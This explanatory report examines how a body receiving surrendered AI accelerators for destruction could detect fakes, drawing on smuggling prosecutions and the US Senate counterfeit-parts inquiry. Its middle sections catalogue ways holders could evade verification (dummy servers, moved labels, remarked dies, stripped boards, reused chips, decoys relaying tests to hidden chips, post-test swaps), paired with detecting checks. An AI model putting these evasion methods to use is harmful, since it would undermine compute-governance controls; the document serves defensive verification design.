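# Authenticating surrendered AI chips: detecting counterfeits, relabeling and substitution

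## What is surrendered, and what has to be proved about it

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, together with its memory and the board that carries both. Policy writers commonly use NVIDIA's H100 as a unit, converting other products into "H100-equivalents". Large data centers hold thousands of accelerators. Because the chips are physical objects that only a few factories can make, some writers on AI governance propose to limit AI development by controlling them, and some of their schemes would have owners give chips up for destruction. Authentication takes place between delivery and destruction, when a receiving body establishes that the delivered objects are the chips the holder declared. There is no public record of a surrender program for AI chips, so evidence about how one might fail has to come from related fields, such as counterfeit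 parts in military supply and the smuggling of accelerators.

Suppose a law requires a company to surrender 10,000 H100s. The company files a list of serial numbers and, some weeks later, delivers 10,000 objects with the right shape, weight and labels. Counting the objects shows very little about what they are. Some may be working H100s, but others may be cheaper accelerators under an H100's heat sink, burnt-out boards from the repair trade, or housings with no processor inside.

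A holder who must surrender 10,000 H100s and cheats on one in ten keeps 1,000 genuine chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, puts the mid-2025 price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, which makes those 1,000 chips worth roughly $31 million. The commentary also estimates that 16 H100s would take two years to complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations, the size above which the draft bans training. At that rate, 1,000 would take about twelve days, ignoring losses from linking the chips together.

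### An accelerator from the inside out

The compute die, at the center, is a piece of silicon that carries the circuits that do the calculation. In the H100 it is a little under three centimeters on a side. Some later accelerators join two such dies. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), each a pile of thin memory chips, sit beside the die. An 80-gigabyte H100 has five working stacks. The die and stacks sit on an interposer, a thin layer that carries the dense wiring between them, and the interposer sits on a substrate with electrical contacts underneath. The whole assembly is called the package, which is what most people mean by "the chip".

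Solder joins the package to a circuit board, which also holds the parts that regulate its power. The H100 comes mainly as a flat module that bolts onto a baseboard, often with seven others, or as a card that plugs into a slot in an ordinary server. The server also contains general-purpose processors, network cards, power supplies and cooling.

These levels differ in how easily someone can take them apart. Removing a module or card from a server takes hand tools, and technicians do it whenever a unit fails, so a delivered server may contain any mixture of accelerators. Moving a package from one board to another takes controlled heat and some skill, which a well-equipped electronics repair shop has. A holder with that skill could remove the genuine package, keep it, and solder something else in its place, while the board and all its labels remained authentic.

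The work is much harder inside the package. Thousands of microscopic joints connect the die and the memory stacks to the interposer, and resin fills the gaps. Separating the parts without damage and remounting them would require equipment close to the original packaging plant's. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, as dominant in this kind of packaging, with no current alternative at comparable scale or yield. Most companies probably could not rebuild packages in quantity. A state with its own packaging industry might be able to, and it would gain the HBM, among other parts, which only three firms make. This ranking of difficulty is inferred from how the parts are joined and is not based on a published trial on accelerators.

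A register entry of "10,000 chips" is therefore ambiguous. A serial number on the outside of a module belongs to the board, and the silicon can be separated from the board. The draft agreement touches on this by forbidding anyone to salvage or resell components from decommissioned chips without permission, which implies that the components are worth controlling separately. A receiving body would have to decide which level to check. The compute die is the natural choice because a board cannot compute without one, but an accelerator that arrives with its die and without its memory is also missing a valuable component.

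### Model, identity and condition

Three separate facts about a delivered object need proof. Its model is the type of chip it is, for instance an H100 and not the older and slower A100. Its identity is which individual chip it is, out of all those of the same model. Its condition is whether it is complete and working. An object can pass any one of these checks while it fails the other two:

- A dead H100 from a repair shop, with a copied label, is the right model. It is not the individual that the holder declared, and it does not work.
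- A burnt-out A100 that the holder entered in the register as an H100, under the A100's own serial number, has the right identity: it is the very object behind the entry. The entry gave the wrong model, and the unit is dead.
- A healthy A100 in an H100's housing, carrying the serial number of an H100 that stayed at home, is complete and working. Both its model and its identity are false.

The condition of a surrendered chip matters even if the chip will be shredded, because a dead chip costs the holder almost nothing to give up. If a holder can meet the duty to surrender a working H100 by delivering a dead one, it can buy scrap, hand that over and keep the working chip running. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for example, treats broken and defective chips as functional until an international technical body certifies their destruction.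 This is a sensible guard against secret repair, because broken chips stay on the register. But it also gives a dead chip the same status as a working one, so the agreement would need a further rule to stop holders from substituting unregistered scrap for working chips.

Identity matters for the accuracy of the records. If the holder delivers a genuine, working H100 other than the one declared, destroying it still reduces the world's stock of working H100s by one. But the declared chip is then recorded as destroyed while it is still in use, and nobody will look for it. Identity also links a delivered chip to the manufacturer's production and sales records. Without that link, an investigator can tell that chips are missing but not which ones or who last had them. A program meant only to reduce total computing power could put model and condition first, but one that relied on its register afterwards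 would need identity as well.

### Registers, consolidation and destruction in published proposals

Most published schemes start with a registry. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that chip producers, sellers and resellers report transfers of advanced AI chips to an international registry, and that each chip be given a physical identifier during production. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a central database that logs serial numbers, owners, declared uses and transfers from the point of manufacture. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation an IAEA for AI an NPT for AI*, makes unique identifiers and a registry the first phase of a "Secure Chips Agreement" modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

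*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a registry that would track chips until they are destroyed. It compares this to nuclear material accountancy and rates registries as feasible in the near term. The comparison makes chips seem slightly easier to account for than they are. Inspectors can weigh and assay uranium, and kilograms of the same enrichment are interchangeable, but a chip registry tracks individual chips and so depends on a secure link between each entry and one physical chip.

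*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* goes further than registration. Its Article V would bring every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s into declared, monitored facilities within 120 days, though owners could keep title to their chips. Within the same 120 days, each state would file a register of these clusters and then update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the location, type and quantity of the chips, their interconnects, and "serial or other unique identifiers where available". Type corresponds to a chip's model and the serial number partly to its identity, but the register would not cover condition. When chips leave service, their destruction would be overseen, follow approved methods and be certified. The draft leaves the details to an annex that has not yet been written.

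Two other texts treat destroying chips as a sanction. If Anyone Builds It's *Article V Chip Consolidation*, a version of the same article that accompanies a book, notes that gathering chips in known places would make them easier to destroy if a state persisted in violating the treaty. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes a scenario in which the United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's if the deal broke down. Neither country would surrender its chips, but authenticity would still matter, because the threat of destruction would not deter a country whose data centers held only decoys.

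This literature contains little on how to check that a chip is the declared one. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes how to add an identifier cheaply without harming the chip as an open question, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists designing hard-to-spoof chip IDs as an unsolved problem. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements into 34 categories. Seven of the proposals include a register of chip locations, six include production tracking, and only one would consolidate chips in monitored facilities. None of the categories covers chip destruction or the authentication of a delivered chip.

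The omission is understandable, since these proposals mostly concern running data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors count the chips in a data center and install cameras to make sure none leaves. If the data center is drawing power and doing useful work, inspectors can fairly safely assume that the objects in the racks are accelerators, though not that every one is the declared model. They can't safely assume either about chips that arrive on a pallet. The draft agreement itself notes, in discussing factories, that a chip's function and capabilities are hard to tell from its outward characteristics.

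### How surrender differs from buying parts

Nearly all experience with fake chips comes from procurement, where a buyer pays for a part and receives something worse. The same inspection methods apply to surrendered chips, but the party surrendering them has different incentives from someone selling fakes.

A counterfeiter who sells fake chips profits only if each one costs less to make than it sells for. A holder who surrenders fakes is trying to keep the real chips, so it can spend up to the value of a retained H100 on each decoy. That value is about $31,000 at the mid-2025 price, and a government that wants the computing power for a weapons or intelligence program may value it at much more. The holder can therefore afford decoys that would make no commercial sense, including ones with real but inferior silicon inside.

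The deliverer may also be a state, as research on verifying AI agreements generally assumes. Scher and Thiergart plan for well-resourced state actors, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, ask for methods that hold up against states determined to conceal non-compliance. A state can examine its decoys in its own laboratories before shipping them. It may be able to order a domestic chipmaker to produce parts or a customs office to produce paperwork. It may also know the tests in advance, because parties to a treaty would negotiate the technical annex together. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call the two roles Prover and Verifier. Under many treaties each state would play both, so it can use what it learns as Verifier about the strengths of a test when it acts as Prover.

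Timing also favors the deliverer, because a surrendered decoy has to pass as genuine only until the receiving body destroys it. A counterfeit part in a radar set, by contrast, may stay there for years and can be exposed when it fails. Destroying the decoy also removes the best evidence of the fraud, unless someone has kept samples and measurements.

Unlike most buyers, however, the receiving body does not need the chip afterwards. Cutting open a processor to inspect the die destroys it, so a buyer opens only a handful from each lot. The receiving body can grind down, dissolve or overheat anything it receives, limited only by laboratory time and cost. It can also test a unit electrically and then cut it open, checking each kind of evidence against the other. The electrical test has to come first because a destroyed chip can no longer show that it worked.

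The draft agreement suggests that governments might buy chips from their owners, and buy broken ones at a reduced price to certify their destruction. Payment would give ordinary fraudsters a reason to sell dead chips as working ones, so the program would face this fraud as well as the cheating that would occur without payment.

### Chips that nobody declared

These tests apply only to the chips that are delivered. If the company in the example owned 12,000 H100s but declared only 10,000, and delivered all 10,000 genuine and intact, every check would pass and the company would still have 2,000 chips. Baker and colleagues therefore separate the task of checking declared computing from that of searching for hidden data centers or scattered collections of chips. The search is a large task. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by the research group Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of the world's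 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company, which leaves 4.5 million whose ownership is less certain. Any register that began with new production would also miss older hardware, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that an evader could combine such unregistered chips with tracked ones to push a training run past a legal limit unnoticed.

The deeper the cuts, the larger a gap in the declaration becomes relative to the number of chips a state may keep. Suppose a state owns 100,000 accelerators, its rival knows of only 95,000, and the two agree on a reduction to 10,000. The state surrenders 85,000 chips, all of them genuine, and keeps 15,000, which is 50% more than the agreement allows.

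## How a holder could hand in fakes and keep the genuine chips

A holder that declares all its chips can still keep some of them by delivering other objects in their place. *A Non-invasive Technique to Detect Authentic/Counterfeit SRAM Chips* (Talukder, Ferdaus and Rahman, 2021) lists the usual classes of counterfeit: recycled, remarked, out-of-specification, overproduced, cloned, reverse-engineered and tampered chips, and chips with forged documents. These are ways to cheat a buyer, and some of them matter much less to a body that intends to destroy what it receives.

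### The classes of counterfeit

Recycled chips come off old circuit boards, and dealers sell them as new. Talukder and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the counterfeit market to recycled chips. Buyers object because used chips fail sooner, but a receiving body expects used chips, since most surrendered accelerators will have run in a data center for months or years. Recycling matters to surrender mainly because the people who strip old boards end up with dead processors and bare boards, which a holder could buy as decoys.

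Out-of-specification chips are chips that failed the manufacturer's tests but were relabeled and sold instead of scrapped. They would make excellent decoys, because the silicon is the right model and would pass most visual inspection. To get them, a data-center operator would need an accomplice at the chip manufacturer, the packaging plant or the company that designed the chip, where rejects of a frontier accelerator normally stay. A state that surrendered accelerators made by its own industry could simply collect the rejects.

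Remarking, which means labeling an inferior chip as a better one, works the same way in a surrender as in ordinary counterfeiting. So does forging documents, which could accompany almost any other deception. A holder could forge purchase records, a repair report, or a certificate stating that it had already destroyed some of its chips.

A factory overproduces when it makes more chips than its customer ordered and sells the extras without permission. An overproduced accelerator works as well as any other, so a holder that surrenders one in place of a declared chip gives up as much computing power as it keeps. The larger risk is that overproduced chips appear in no production record and so add to the undeclared stock.

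A holder might gain by changing the model name or serial number that an accelerator reports to the computer it is plugged into. This is milder than tampering in the usual sense, which means altering a chip's design, for instance to add a hidden circuit that opens a back door. A holder gains nothing from a back door in a chip that is about to be shredded.

Cloned chips are the least plausible kind of counterfeit for a frontier accelerator. Cloning copies a chip from its design files, while reverse engineering recovers the circuit from a finished chip. The H100's compute die has about 80 billion transistors, and only a few plants can make anything like it. A working copy would also need HBM and advanced packaging. Anyone who could make working copies would already have a supply of accelerators, and would give up a usable one with each copy surrendered. Making a copy that did not work would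 be a waste of effort, because a scrapped H100 is cheaper and contains the real die. A crude imitation, with the right outline and no useful circuits, is easier to make and only has to look right until someone examines it or switches it on.

### Empty and dummy servers

The cheapest decoy is a server with no accelerators in it. At eight to a server, 10,000 H100s would fill 1,250 servers. A holder could deliver 1,250 real servers with the accelerators removed, or imitation servers that never held any. It would keep every accelerator and need only metal housings that looked and weighed about right. The holder's claims about model, identity and condition would all be false, and anyone who opened a server or connected it to power would find out.

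US prosecutors allege that exporters used this deception on a large scale. In March 2026 they unsealed an indictment against three people associated with Supermicro, a California AI server maker. The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the three had a Southeast Asian company pose as the end user and buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that large numbers of the servers were then sent to China in unmarked boxes without the required US license, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025.

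Supermicro's compliance staff wanted to check that the buyer still had the servers. To satisfy them, the defendants allegedly staged thousands of non-working replicas where the buyer claimed to store its purchases. The compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at an audit in August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). If each was an ordinary eight-accelerator server, the count represented nearly 17,000 accelerators.

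Some of the same replicas were allegedly used again in December 2025, when the US Department of Commerce came to inspect the purchases. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing them. The Department of Justice alleges that the two men unboxed the replicas, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers on both the boxes and the replicas, and then repacked everything in Supermicro's boxes. EconoTimes reports that, according to prosecutors, Sun answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that the indictment also accuses him of making false statements to a Commerce officer.

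The alleged scheme involved more than replicas. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a close reading of the indictment, Chang allegedly worked with the buyer's executives to control access during audits and arranged for a "friendly" auditor. He also allegedly helped produce false leases so that the buyer would seem to have enough data-center space for so many servers.

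Liaw and Sun both pleaded not guilty at first, and the judge set a trial for November 2, 2026, Tom's Hardware reported. Sun changed his plea in October 2026. In a deal with prosecutors, he admitted four counts of conspiracy: to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). He must testify if prosecutors ask, and his sentencing is set for September 2027.

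Liaw still denies the charges. Rubenfeld (2026), in *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*, reported a new trial date of March 2027, and EconoTimes reported in December 2026 that Liaw is due in court on May 3, 2027. Chang is in Taiwan, out of the court's reach. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro. *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) describes the alleged conduct as a breach of the company's compliance controls. Sun's plea is strong evidence that a diversion scheme existed, but no court has yet tested the allegations against Liaw and Chang.

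If that account is right, the replicas passed at least one count. That is weak evidence of their quality, because the buyer controlled the building and a friendly auditor may not have looked closely. A receiving body would hold the servers on its own premises, where staff could open one or plug it in. Replicas could pass there only if staff counted sealed servers and shredded them unopened. Some officials might be tempted to do that if they had more than a thousand servers to process before a legal deadline.

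A partly filled server would be harder to notice. A genuine server with only four accelerators in its eight slots switches on and computes normally, so inspectors have to count accelerators rather than servers.

### Copied and moved labels

A holder can give one object the identity of another by moving a label or printing a second copy of it. This costs almost nothing, but the holder still needs an object to put the label on. If that object is a dummy, everything the holder claims about it is false. A scrapped H100 can be passed off as the H100 that the holder declared, in which case only the claimed identity and condition are false. Either way, the holder keeps the declared chip, now with a different label or none.

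Moved stickers may leave torn edges or traces of glue. Copied stickers make the same serial number appear twice, which can be detected if someone compares the records. The surest sign is a mismatch between the label and the number stored in the electronics, because replacing a sticker doesn't change the stored number.

Smugglers relabel chips for the opposite reason, to disguise genuine accelerators as less valuable goods. US authorities announced one such case, Operation Gatekeeper, in December 2025. In the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, prosecutors allege that people working for Fanyue Gong, the owner of a New York technology company, replaced the NVIDIA labels on accelerators in several US warehouses with labels for "SANDKYAN", a company that did not exist. The shipping papers described the goods as generic computer parts.

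Prosecutors also charged Benlin Yuan, the chief executive of an IT services company in Virginia. They allege that he helped recruit people to inspect the mislabeled accelerators for a Hong Kong logistics company and agreed to tell them not to mention China. After federal officers detained some of the equipment, he allegedly directed discussions about a story that would get it released.

In October 2025, a third man, Alan Hao Hsu, and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s (a later version with more memory). They falsified the shipping papers to conceal what the goods were and where they were going. The Wire China, citing court documents, describes a $55.6 million order for 300 baseboards carrying 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s,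 or about $23,000 per accelerator.

The court scheduled Hsu's sentencing for February 18, 2026. The claim about the SANDKYAN labels comes from the complaint against Gong, and no conviction on that point has been reported. The Department of Justice still described the conspiracy as alleged in a later summary of the year's cases, and EconoTimes still called the relabeling an allegation in December 2026.

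A holder surrendering chips could combine the two kinds of relabeling by putting the H100's label on a decoy and a false label on the H100. The holder could then store the H100 or ship it as ordinary equipment. Relabeling does not change the electronic chip ID, a number written into the die at manufacture. If investigators later found the hidden H100, they could read its ID and see that the register listed the chip as destroyed, but only if someone had recorded the ID beforehand.

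### Cheaper silicon under a better name

Unlike relabeling, remarking changes the markings on the processor itself. The best public examples are fakes of the RTX 4090, an NVIDIA gaming graphics card that sold for $1,500 or more. Its die is called the AD102, and NVIDIA prints that name on it.

Northwest Repair, an American repair business that publishes videos of its work, has exposed two such cards. The Tom's Hardware article *Scam Nvidia RTX 4090 uses a relabeled RTX 3080 Ti GPU* describes one with a GA102, the previous generation's die. The forger had polished off the original marking and laser-engraved the newer die's name, AD102. The memory chips also had false markings. According to Tom's Hardware, only the position of one resistor beside the die distinguished the forgery from a real AD102.

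The second card was a better forgery. Heise's *Almost perfect forgery* reports that the forger had mounted an older die, engraved "AD102-300-A1", on the genuine board of an Asus RTX 4090, with sanded and relabeled memory around it. The repairer routinely moves processors between boards, but he did not spot the fake at first. The card showed no image, and he measured many short circuits. Under the microscope he saw a spot of glue and some missing components, then noticed that the capacitors on the package belonged to the older generation. He concluded that only a graphics card factory could have mounted the chips so neatly. This is one expert's judgment from one card, but it suggests that some forgers have industrial equipment.

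Other fakes are much cruder. Mujtaba's *Scammers Now Selling Fake NVIDIA RTX Graphics Cards With Glued-Down Plastic GPUs* describes an RTX 4090 with a piece of plastic in place of the die. The lettering was in the wrong typeface and gave 2030 as the year of manufacture. A QR code was missing and the capacitors were in the wrong places. The buyer saw none of this until he removed the cooler, the block of metal and fans that covers the processor.

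None of these cards worked, and in each case someone discovered the forgery only after opening the card. The forgers needed the cards to look genuine from the outside only until the buyer paid, so these cases provide little evidence about whether a remarked card could also pass a functional test. The two reports on the Northwest Repair cards disagree on whether the older die could have run on the newer board. Tom's Hardware describes the two dies as pin-compatible, while Heise reports that they are wired differently.

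A holder surrendering accelerators could afford a more convincing fake than the plastic one, which was on sale for about $220, less than a hundredth of the value of an H100. It could keep an H100 and hand in a working A100 in an H100's housing, gaining the difference in value between the two. The holder would have to change the name that the A100 reports, and could not make it as fast as an H100. A performance test should therefore expose the substitution, and so should a photograph of the die.

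Photographs of the die would be less useful for telling apart models that share a design. NVIDIA's H800, which it made for the Chinese market, is essentially an H100 with slower links to other accelerators. A laboratory that opened the package would probably see no difference between the two. Inspectors would have to measure the speed of the links, or read the settings that NVIDIA fixed in the chip at the factory.

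### Boards without their processors

A holder can remove the genuine die instead of bringing in a cheaper one. The holder keeps the package containing the die and gives the receiving body the board with its real serial number.

A trade in stripped graphics cards already exists. Heise reports that businesses take processors from gaming cards and put them on new boards for AI data centers, partly because export restrictions have created a gray market for fast chips. Some of the leftover cards, which have no processor or memory, are then sold as complete. Gaming cards have separate memory chips soldered to the board, so a repairer can remove them one by one. An H100's HBM is in the same package as the die, so removing the package removes both.

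The holder keeps the most valuable part of the accelerator but needs another compatible board to use it. It might get one from a dead H100. It could then put the dead package on the declared board and deliver a unit that looks complete, with the right serial number and a real H100 die. The unit's declared condition would be false. Its declared identity would also be false if the register tracks dies, but formally correct if the register tracks only boards, even though the holder has kept the declared die.

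An empty board is obvious once someone removes the heat sink, but a substitute package is harder to spot. Heise lists discoloration from excessive heat, glue around badly mounted chips, and short circuits as the usual signs of removed parts. The second Northwest Repair card had short circuits but no discoloration and hardly any glue, so a board that looks clean does not prove that the package is original.

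### Dead and worn units

A holder who hands in a dead H100 does not need to forge the hardware, because the board, package and die are all genuine. A laboratory that cut the unit open might confirm that it was the right model. The holder misrepresents only the unit's condition, and also its identity if they bought it as scrap and gave it a declared chip's label. The holder must find enough dead units, competing with repairers who also want them.

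A holder who hands in dead chips can also claim that they failed recently in ordinary use or were damaged on the way to the receiving body, which will be true of some chips. Suppose the receiving body regards a 2% failure rate as normal. A company surrendering 10,000 H100s could then include 200 dead ones without raising suspicion and keep 200 working chips, worth about $6.2 million. A plastic die would be proof of fraud, but inspectors who found a dead H100 would need records from before the delivery to determine when it died.

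Handing in worn chips that still work is a weaker deception. A holder that can choose will surrender its oldest chips and keep the newest. This is allowed if the law only requires a certain number of working H100s. If it requires particular chips, the holder has falsified the identity of the chips it surrendered and gained a few more years of service from the newer ones it kept.

### The same chip twice

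A holder with enough genuine chips to pass one inspection may be able to reuse them to pass several. Suppose the receiving body tests 10,000 H100s in 20 batches of 500 and returns each batch to the holder's warehouse until the day of destruction. The holder could send the same 500 chips 20 times under different labels. Every test would correctly find 500 working H100s, but from the second batch onward they would not be the chips identified on their labels. The holder could keep using the other 9,500 chips, but would still need substitutes for them on the day of destruction.

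The holder needs spare labels and access to the chips between tests. The only trace is an electronic chip ID or some other fingerprint that appears twice in the records, so an inspector who looks at one batch at a time would have no reason for doubt. The Supermicro replicas were allegedly reused in a similar way in August and December 2025, with two different groups of inspectors who may never have compared what they saw.

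The holder could also hand in a decoy that electronically relays the receiving body's test queries to a genuine chip hidden elsewhere and returns that chip's responses.

### A swap after testing

The last opportunity to substitute fakes comes after the tests. The holder delivers genuine, working chips, and the receiving body tests and records them correctly. Then someone replaces them with decoys before they reach the shredder. The decoys can be of poor quality, since they need only the right labels and a plausible appearance until the shredder destroys them.

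The holder gets back its entire delivery if the swap succeeds. It mainly needs access, such as a storeroom key, control of the truck or a bribed member of staff. A swap may leave a broken seal, a gap in the camera footage or a unit whose electronic chip ID no longer matches the test record. Once the chips are destroyed, there may be only fragments to examine, so the safeguards have to work while the chips are in storage and transit.

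### Checks against each deception

A holder could mix these methods, for instance by hiding some dead units and a few remarked ones among thousands of genuine chips. Each check can catch a deception only in the units inspectors use it on. The pairings in the table are mostly inferences from how each deception works, because nobody has published a trial of the checks on surrendered accelerators.

| Deception | What is false | What the holder keeps | What the holder needs | Checks that should catch it |
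|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty or dummy server | Model, identity and condition | All the accelerators | Empty servers or replicas | Opening the server, counting the accelerators, switching it on |
| Copied or moved label | Identity, and whatever else is false about the unit beneath | The declared chip | A label and a unit to carry it | Comparing the label with the electronic chip ID, searching the register for duplicates |
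| Non-working older or imitation die with false markings | Model, identity and condition | The declared chip | Cheap dies and engraving equipment | Removing the heat sink, microscope inspection, switching it on |
| Working but cheaper accelerator | Model and identity | The better accelerator | A cheaper working unit and a way to change the name it reports | Tests of speed, memory and links, inspection of the die if the designs differ |
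| Genuine board without its original package | Condition, and identity if the register tracks dies | The die and HBM | Repair equipment and another board | Removing the heat sink, switching it on, reading the electronic chip ID |
| Dead unit | Condition, and often identity | A working chip | Scrapped accelerators | Running the unit, comparing it with earlier records of the declared chip |
| Same chip presented twice | Identity | The chips never presented | Access to chips between tests, and spare labels | Comparing electronic chip IDs or fingerprints across all batches |
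| Swap after testing | Model, identity and condition of the replacement | The tested chips | Access to storage, transport or staff | Seals and cameras, a second identity check just before destruction |

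## What counterfeit parts in US defense supply have shown

The best-documented inquiry into counterfeit electronics is the US Senate Armed Services Committee's investigation of the military's supply chain, announced in March 2011. The committee held a hearing that November and published its report in May 2012. The parts it examined were mostly small chips and transistors, many of them for older equipment and some worth only a few dollars. They have little in common physically with an H100, but the record shows where fakes got past people who wanted genuine parts and what eventually exposed them.

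### How the inquiry gathered its cases

Staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2012) asked several large defense contractors, and some of the companies that test parts for them, for cases of suspected counterfeits they had found in 2009 and 2010. The companies reported about 1,800 cases. According to the summary released with the committee's report, these involved more than a million parts from more than 650 suppliers, an average of over 550 parts per case. The committee counted used parts sold as new as well as outright fakes. It called the parts "suspect" because, under industry standards, only the manufacturer can declare a part counterfeit.

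Staff then chose about 100 cases and traced the parts back from buyer to seller. Over the whole investigation, they reviewed more than 100,000 pages of invoices, purchase orders and test reports. They traced the parts to China in more than 70% of the cases, and in most of the rest to places in Britain and Canada known for reselling Chinese parts. The 70% figure covers only the traced cases, although press reports such as Nextgov's *More than a million fake parts suspected in defense supply system* (2012) seemed to apply it to all the suspected parts. China refused the investigators visas, so they could name sellers in Shenzhen but could not visit the workshops.

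The figure of 1,800 depends on how thoroughly the companies inspected their parts, since a contractor that did no inspections would have no cases to report. An earlier Department of Commerce survey of 387 companies and organizations recorded 3,868 incidents in 2005 and 9,356 in 2008. The rise could mean more fakes, more inspection or both. Neither count gives the share of purchased parts that were counterfeit, which is needed to estimate how often fakes get through.

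Official reports covered even fewer cases. The Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP), a Pentagon-run system for warning other buyers about bad parts, received only 271 reports of suspect counterfeits in 2009 and 2010. Even if each report had covered a different one of the committee's cases, about 85% of those cases would have gone unreported to GIDEP. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys most of the military's spare parts, did not report consistently to GIDEP or keep its own list of the counterfeits it had received.

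### From scrap to a Navy aircraft

One of the traced parts was a chip in the P-8A Poseidon, a Boeing 737 that the Navy uses to hunt submarines. The chip was in a module that warns the pilot when ice builds up on the aircraft, and it had the markings of Xilinx, an American chipmaker. *The Committee's Investigation into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense* (2012), the transcript of the Senate Armed Services Committee's November hearing, gives the chip's route from a seller in Shenzhen. The steps before that seller come from witnesses' general accounts of the trade.

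Thomas Sharpe, vice president of SMT Corporation, a parts distributor with its own test laboratory, visited the Chinese city of Shantou in 2008. He saw piles of components that workers had burned off old circuit boards. People washed the parts in a river, dried them on the bank and sorted them on the sidewalk. Counterfeiters sand the part number and date code off such parts, often recoat the surface to hide the scratches, and print new markings. BAE Systems, which made the P-8A's ice detection module, later concluded that someone had probably sanded and remarked the module's chips.

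Parts like these go to Shenzhen for sale in markets and online. One local man, Sharpe's interpreter, estimated that 30 to 40% of the parts that brokers sold in the Shenzhen market were counterfeit. Some sellers even filled orders for parts that did not exist. Four vendors supplied parts that GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, had ordered under invented part numbers.

An affiliate of A Access Electronics, a Shenzhen company, sold the P-8A chips to Abacus Technologies, a broker in Florida. Abacus could have asked for documents tracing the chips to Xilinx or paid for a test, but the hearing record contains no mention of either. A broker that plans to resell parts has little to gain from finding fault with them.

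Abacus sold the chips to Tandex Test Labs in California, which had the best chance to stop them. BAE had hired Tandex to find about 300 chips and screen them for signs of counterfeiting. Tandex screened the first 50 and sent the other 250 or so to BAE without inspecting them, for reasons the transcript doesn't give. The arrangement was weak in any case, because a company that sells the parts it inspects loses a sale each time it rejects one.

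BAE could have examined the chips when they arrived. Its engineers later found bent leads, inconsistent markings, and differences in size between chips that should have been nearly identical. Much of this would have been visible without a laboratory, but BAE had paid for screening and presumably relied on it. Boeing then received the chip inside a finished module, where it could not be seen. Charles Dabundo, Boeing's program manager for the aircraft, assumed that the module had passed an acceptance test before delivery, but a used chip that still works can pass such a test.

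The fraud was discovered by accident in December 2009, when a module failed on Boeing's flight line and the chip was found loose inside it, having fallen out of its socket. BAE investigated and told Boeing in January 2010 that the chips were unacceptable and should be replaced. By June, BAE was calling them a long-term reliability concern that customers could fix at their convenience. Boeing's commercial aircraft division decided to replace a module only when it needed repair anyway. Its procedures called for telling customers about a bad part only if it affected safety or required maintenance, so the Navy heard nothing until August 2011, after the committee had started asking questions. A module with a suspect chip stayed on a test aircraft until October.

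### Checks that failed and checks that worked

In the committee's other two detailed cases, the checks failed at different points. L-3 Communications made cockpit displays for the C-27J, an Air Force transport plane, and bought memory chips for them through a distributor in California. The distributor's supplier in China, Hong Dark Electronic Trade, chose 18 chips and sent them for testing, which found them authentic. The supplier then sold more than 10,000 others, which L-3 accepted without further tests, as its procedures at the time allowed.

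By November 2010 the chips' failure rate had risen from 8.5% to 27%, and one had failed on an aircraft in service. A laboratory then found recoated surfaces and other abnormalities, but L-3 had already put chips from the lot into more than 500 displays. The seller had picked the chips for the original test, so the results may have been accurate for those chips but not for the rest of the lot. A holder surrendering accelerators would have the same opportunity if it could choose which units the receiving body tested.

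Random selection by the buyer is safer, but only if the seller cannot predict it. Many small components come on long reels, and buyers often test a few from the beginning, middle and end, so counterfeiters have spliced genuine parts into those places. The equivalent in a surrender would be a pallet with real H100s only in the boxes that inspectors usually open.

The last case concerned transistors in the night-vision and targeting system of the SH-60B, a Navy helicopter. They went from a seller in Shenzhen to a British distributor, a Californian company, and then Thomson Broadcast in Massachusetts. Thomson sent them to a recycling company, Technology Conservation Group (TCG), in 72 pounds of surplus stock that it had labeled as scrap. TCG sold some of the transistors as new to Texas Spectrum Electronics because they seemed to be in their original packaging. Texas Spectrum built a component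 for Raytheon, which made the targeting system.

Two other customers properly inspected transistors from the same lot and rejected them because of their condition. A laboratory hired by one of these customers told TCG that the parts were suspect, but TCG did not tell Texas Spectrum, which had already bought its share. Raytheon learned of the problem only from the Senate investigators. Fairchild Semiconductor, whose name was on the transistors, told the committee that it did not believe it had made them.

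Ordinary inspection could have caught these fakes, but in all three cases they still went into equipment. Equipment failures exposed two of them, and Senate staff found the third. A receiving body that shreds the chips it accepts would have no chance to discover a fake later.

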